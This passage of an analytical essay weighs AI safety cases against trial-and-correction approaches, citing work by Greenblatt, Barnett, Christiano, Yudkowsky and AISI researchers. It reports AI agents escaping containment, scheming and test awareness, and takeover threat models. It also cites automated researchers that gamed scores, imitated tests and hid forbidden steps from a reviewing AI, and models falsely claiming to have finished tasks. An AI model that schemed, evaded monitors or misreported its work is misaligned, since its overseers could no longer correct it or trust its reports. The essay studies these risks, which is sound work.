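Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AIs that outperform top human experts at almost all mental work. One obstacle, he thinks, is that they would probably have to stop the most capable states from stealing their AIs, even when those states try their hardest, and no company is likely to manage this in time. OpenAI's containment measures, as Bu and The Indian Express describe them, are mostly meant to stop an AI from escaping rather than to prevent theft.

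Another obstacle is "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it works towards its own. Greenblatt thinks current tests can't rule this out. If all the evidence turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate to about 3%, but he gives that only a 15% chance of happening. The developer would then need further evidence strong enough to divide the odds by 13:

3/97 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

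Some of that evidence might come from "control", safeguards that would work even against a scheming AI. Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that companies couldn't reduce the risk tenfold this way without becoming uncompetitive. Even a tenfold reduction would leave 0.31%, just over his limit. A fourfold reduction would leave about 0.8%, which is below 1% but doesn't count theft or people who use AIs to seize power.

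He also distinguishes between an AI being safe and its developers knowing that it is. An AI might have an 80% chance of being harmless while its developers have no way to find out whether it is. They might then easily meet Yudkowsky's limit of 50% and still be unable to make a high-assurance case. Earlier AIs could help with the research, and Greenblatt generously estimates that they might add six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from AIs capable enough to need a safety case of their own.

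He doesn't expect a company that lacks such a case to stop by itself, because the pause would probably last many years and destroy its competitive position. In many situations he wouldn't want the more responsible companies to stop either, since they could use their AIs to reduce the danger from others. He thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year. He expects some would pause if they believed the risk was above 50%.

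OpenAI's behaviour since then counts partly against this prediction. Greenblatt wrote that few companies had officially said that slowing down for safety might ever be good, and OpenAI has now said so and slowed down. It has also cancelled a model because of bad test results, so its tests can affect its decisions. But Greenblatt was writing about pauses of many years, and he had predicted that companies would accept short delays. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and training resumed 11 days after the September escape.

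The September proposal doesn't answer his argument, because it doesn't require high assurance. A company could follow every guideline and approve a run whose risk was far above 0.25%. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project expects something like this to happen. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for an AI capable enough to be dangerous, so companies under pressure to continue would make confusing arguments and carry on with "a stamp of approval".

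Westover criticises a scheme in which outside auditors can halt a company's development. His worry applies more strongly to OpenAI's version, where insiders hold the vetoes. He also objects that companies would check for danger only before deployment, which may be too late. OpenAI's plan is better on that point because the check comes during training. Westover would rather slow AI research immediately, for example by barring companies from using any AI less than six months old to develop new ones, and work on the science of risk assessment in the meantime.

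On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers agree on limits to how far AIs may surpass human abilities, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Their proposal partly addresses the problem of competition, because common standards would let a careful company slow down without losing ground to its rivals. Greenblatt thought no company could do that alone.

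The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also miss improvements that come from reasoning step by step, so an AI could become considerably more capable without appearing to approach a limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

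Greenblatt's objections concern time, security and competition, and none shows that a 0.25% case is impossible in principle. A government could give companies more time by holding them all to the same rule. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that risks now arise while companies are still developing their AIs. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on companies.

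## The critics' alternative: making AI safe by trial and correction

After its agents escaped, OpenAI looked for the cause, fixed what had failed and resumed training. Many critics of the pessimists think people should make AI safe in much the same way. Nobody had to show in advance that the first cars were safe. People drove them and crashed, and over the decades added seatbelts, crumple zones and speed limits.

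Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to have AI do all human work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They acknowledge in their first sentence that critics expect their work to destroy the world.

Their main evidence is the history of language models. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions, even though nobody had discovered a "solution" to alignment. The company released each model, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next one. Millions of people now use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and often give them new tools, but they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

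Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between an AI too weak to resist correction and one strong enough to kill everybody. Microsoft is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can see problems and fix them. They compare this to genetically engineering people to be smarter. After enough generations the engineered people could defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice trouble before then.

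Correction also has to change an AI's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can do this reliably. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can only adjust genes, which don't record what a person learns during life, while training directly adjusts every number in a network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

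The critics' harshest complaint is that nothing could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI misbehaves, that supports the theory, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The critics also object that the book allows no partial solutions, because in the book's view people either solve alignment or die. That objection is fair on Mowshowitz's reading of the book, in which any flaw in a superintelligence's aims is fatal, but less fair on Bensinger's, in which alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

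### One critical try doesn't mean no practice

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he disagreed that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and accused Yudkowsky of shifting from the first claim to the second. Researchers can already build toy models of alignment failures, for example, and they have standards for interpretability that their tools don't yet meet.

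Christiano also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities for long. Developers constantly reward AIs for impressive work, so training should weed out any that hold back. By the time an AI can design a revolutionary technology, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

He still disagrees with Mechanize. He thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience won't force them to solve it until it is too late. Customers soon complain to a carmaker if its brakes fail, but they would have no reason to complain about an AI that does excellent work while waiting for a chance to seize power.

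Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. Astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA had practised in less dangerous but similar enough conditions. So having only one try is frightening only if failure is fairly likely and nobody can learn enough from safer cases, and that claim needs its own argument.

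Carlsmith's essay also reveals a weakness in the comparison with Microsoft. He thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over, and should try to. But to restrain one superhuman AI, they will probably need others to handle cybersecurity and monitor it. Those AIs might be able to take over by working together, or even without any agreement if enough of them grabbed power at about the same time, for instance during a war. Each AI could therefore be in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe even though people could no longer correct AIs as a group.

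Yudkowsky replied to this line of criticism in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He asks whether people can learn enough from earlier AIs, and denies ever saying that they should learn nothing from them. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had vacuum chambers, an excellent grasp of the physics and experience from earlier probes. It lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

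His other example from Mars, the Viking 1 lander, bears more directly on trial and correction. Its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix faults after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. By then it had been working on Mars for six years, so remote repair isn't hopeless. But it depends on the means of repair still working, and an AI that didn't want people to change its aims would have a reason to attack those means.

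In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, people on both sides concluded that they agree some evidence from weak AIs will transfer to strong ones, but disagree about how much. One reader asked whether an AI's first attempt at a takeover would also be a single try, and so likely to fail. Another replied that both sides in a war get only one try, and that one of them often wins, because it only has to blunder less than the other. This is a good reason not to infer long odds just from having one try. But an AI planning a takeover could choose when to start, and people might not know that the contest had begun.

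### Tests that an AI has no reason to fail

S.K., a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in an annotated reply to Mechanize that a record of good behaviour might mean little, because no present AI could survive without people and so none would gain anything by destroying humanity. An AI should therefore leave people alone for now, whether its aims are good or terrible. Bob, Soares's mock dictator, has the same reason to behave while the townspeople can still throw him out.

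This is a problem for the rule of three, because its limit of 3/*n* assumes that the trials resemble real use. Take an AI that turns on people only when it thinks it would win, and let *f* be the fraction of trials in which it thinks so. Only *fn* trials test what matters, so the limit becomes

3 ÷ (*fn*).

With 30,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.01% if every trial looks to the AI like a real chance of winning (*f* = 1), and about 10% if only one in a thousand does. If none does, there is no limit, however many trials the tester runs.

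Testers can raise *f* by setting traps, such as a fake opportunity to escape. The method still works if the AI sees through some of them. Suppose it recognises 90% of 30,000 traps and the rest are a fair sample of real opportunities. That leaves 3,000 useful trials and a limit of 0.1%. But if it recognises them all, the tester learns nothing about what it would do with a real opportunity. S.K. thinks today's leading AIs probably know when someone is testing them, but gives no data for this in the reply. Anthropic admits a similar doubt in its August risk report.

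Pessimists argue that good and bad AIs would both behave well at present. If so, good behaviour is evidence of neither safety nor danger. Barnett and colleagues are right that confidence in disaster then has to come from somewhere else, and right to want a theory that makes predictions about AIs people can study.

One prediction from Christiano's side comes from the alignment researcher Sam Marks, whom a commenter quotes under Yudkowsky's post. Marks suggested that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Clumsy early attempts would give researchers something to work on. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that AIs don't always wait to misbehave until they can avoid being caught. That supports the critics' claim that failures will be visible, though it isn't reassuring about how AIs behave.

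Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and the first AI that could kill everyone. He suspects they assume a sudden jump in intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. If progress is gradual, correction might keep working from one generation of AI to the next.

But an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. For example, an AI might stand to gain as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one, and have no other objection to trying. It would stay obedient at a 45% chance of success but attempt a takeover at 55%, with no gradual change in its behaviour beforehand to serve as a warning.

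The critics can answer that AIs will differ from one another. A reckless one might try at a 5% chance of success and would usually fail visibly, warning people about the more patient ones. This seems to me the best reason to expect useful warnings. It is weaker if most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models, because copies with the same aims and information will tend to reach the same decision at the same time.

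### Having each AI align the next

The LessWrong essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more detailed plan for correction. It calls an AI takeover plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky has no good reason to put the chance above 98% and that the book's arguments are compatible with anything between 10% and 90%.

The essay describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if people could give it unlimited power and it would still keep democratic institutions in charge. Most humans would fail. The author had a seemingly kind friend at college who said he would, if he could, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. (This is worth remembering when Barnett and colleagues say that the bad behaviour of AIs is human rather than alien.)

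The author argues that the first AIs don't have to pass. They only have to follow instructions on research tasks that people can still check, such as those that would take a human expert 12 months. People then ask them to build an AI that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, and that AI builds the next one. A 12-month AI could supervise a 24-month one by splitting the checking among many copies of itself. It could also collect difficult forecasting questions from the past and withhold the answers from the 24-month AI.

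An AI near the start of this chain might be able to seize power, but only by disobeying instructions on a task much like the ones it was trained on. Nobody would have put it in charge of an army and told it to do what it thought best. The author imagines running 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 years of research each year. But on research that has to happen in sequence, the copies would make only ten years of progress each year.

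One commenter objected that the plan assumes what it needs to prove. Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks, even though these are easy to check because another program can detect whether it altered the tests. Nobody has an equally good way to check whether a change to an AI will make it more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. The author replied that people only have to align one AI themselves, and that it doesn't have to be much smarter than they are.

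Small steps also add up. If each handover preserves good aims with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, ten handovers preserve them with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

That is too gloomy if people can notice and repair the early failures. If only the last three handovers happen after AIs have become too strong to correct, and everything before them went well, the chance of success is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance is lower if people missed an earlier mistake, because an AI with subtly wrong aims would then be building and checking its successors.

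In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at Britain's AI Security Institute, explain how people might miss such a mistake even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They agree that science usually corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave the idea up after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That error killed nobody, but in alignment the experiment that reveals the error might be the release of a dangerous AI.

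Researchers must therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the AI they care about. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically unreliable. Training AIs to satisfy human reviewers makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers don't notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, a research AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the AI under study that it is being tested.

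Bowkis and colleagues cite current failure rates on programming tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors today. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder as the work gets harder to check, though they don't rule out that better training or oversight will solve the problem.

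### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts to fix them

Where people can measure a fault, AIs are already good at repairing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking, inventing facts and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get around an AI's safeguards. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The researchers paired each fault with a small open model of about two to seven billion parameters.

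For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The researchers didn't allow the AIs to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use any data from the tests. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

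The score came from three to five public tests of the same fault. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%.

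If it makes no progress on one of the tests, the whole score is zero.

The AIs made significant progress on all ten faults. For each one, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the AIs had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the baseline in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let the AIs optimise for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. So improvements don't generalise automatically, even for small models and simple faults, but measuring a fault in several ways can make them generalise better.

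Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the AIs an advantage. The humans had one attempt each and couldn't revise it, while the AIs' result was the best of roughly 150. But the AIs cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a company could afford many more attempts by AIs than by humans.

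Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, or about 38, for cheating. That figure covers only the cases that the monitoring caught. Some AIs resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their code.

The experiment is good evidence for what Barnett and colleagues say about patching, since it suggests that correcting a fault found in tests may soon take little time and money. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. A model 4.7 times as large is still small, and four such jumps would only take a model from two billion parameters to about a trillion. More importantly, none of the models could have won a conflict with humanity, so the experiment couldn't include a fault that appears only when an AI can win. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public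 tests partly because automating this work is comparatively safe, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research that people can't check.

### When would the critics stop?

Trial and correction is also a safety standard, so the questions about risk, evidence, coverage and authority apply to it too. Barnett and colleagues use experience with deployed AIs as evidence. Their approach mainly covers known faults, because they think the most plausible future risks have precedents in present AIs, such as flattery and cheating for rewards. Developers decide what to fix. In their essay, Barnett and colleagues don't say how much risk they would tolerate, or what failure rate or warning sign would persuade them to stop.

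This omission weakens the critics' complaint that the pessimists' theory can't be refuted. The attack on Hugging Face happened eight months after the critics published their essay. A supporter could say that the attack confirmed their forecast about cheating for rewards, and that OpenAI then made its systems safer. But if every failure that people survive counts as a successful lesson, only a failure that kills everyone could refute the critics' method.

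A falling failure rate wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose each generation of AIs fails half as often as the last, but each failure does ten times as much harm because people have given the AIs more power. Expected harm then grows fivefold with each generation and is 125 times higher after three, even though the AIs look more reliable. The FAA's limits for aircraft allow for this by requiring failures to become about a hundred times rarer with each step up in severity. Supporters of trial and correction could adopt a similar rule and agree to stop when AIs break it.

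They could also watch whether repairs last and whether people can still make them. An AI that repeats a dangerous kind of behaviour that its developer claimed to have fixed is a worse sign than one that does something new. An attempt to disable monitoring or influence the training of a successor would be worse still, because it would threaten people's ability to correct AIs. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described the whole problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast its controllers can bring it back. On that view, the time to stop is when AIs can do irreversible damage faster than people can detect and contain it.

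The LessWrong essay comes closer than Barnett and colleagues to naming a warning sign. The plan to have each AI align the next depends on AIs that can do a year's research without scheming against their developers, and the essay admits that they might scheme by default. If researchers found these AIs scheming, the plan would have failed at its first step, when people might still be able to switch the AIs off.
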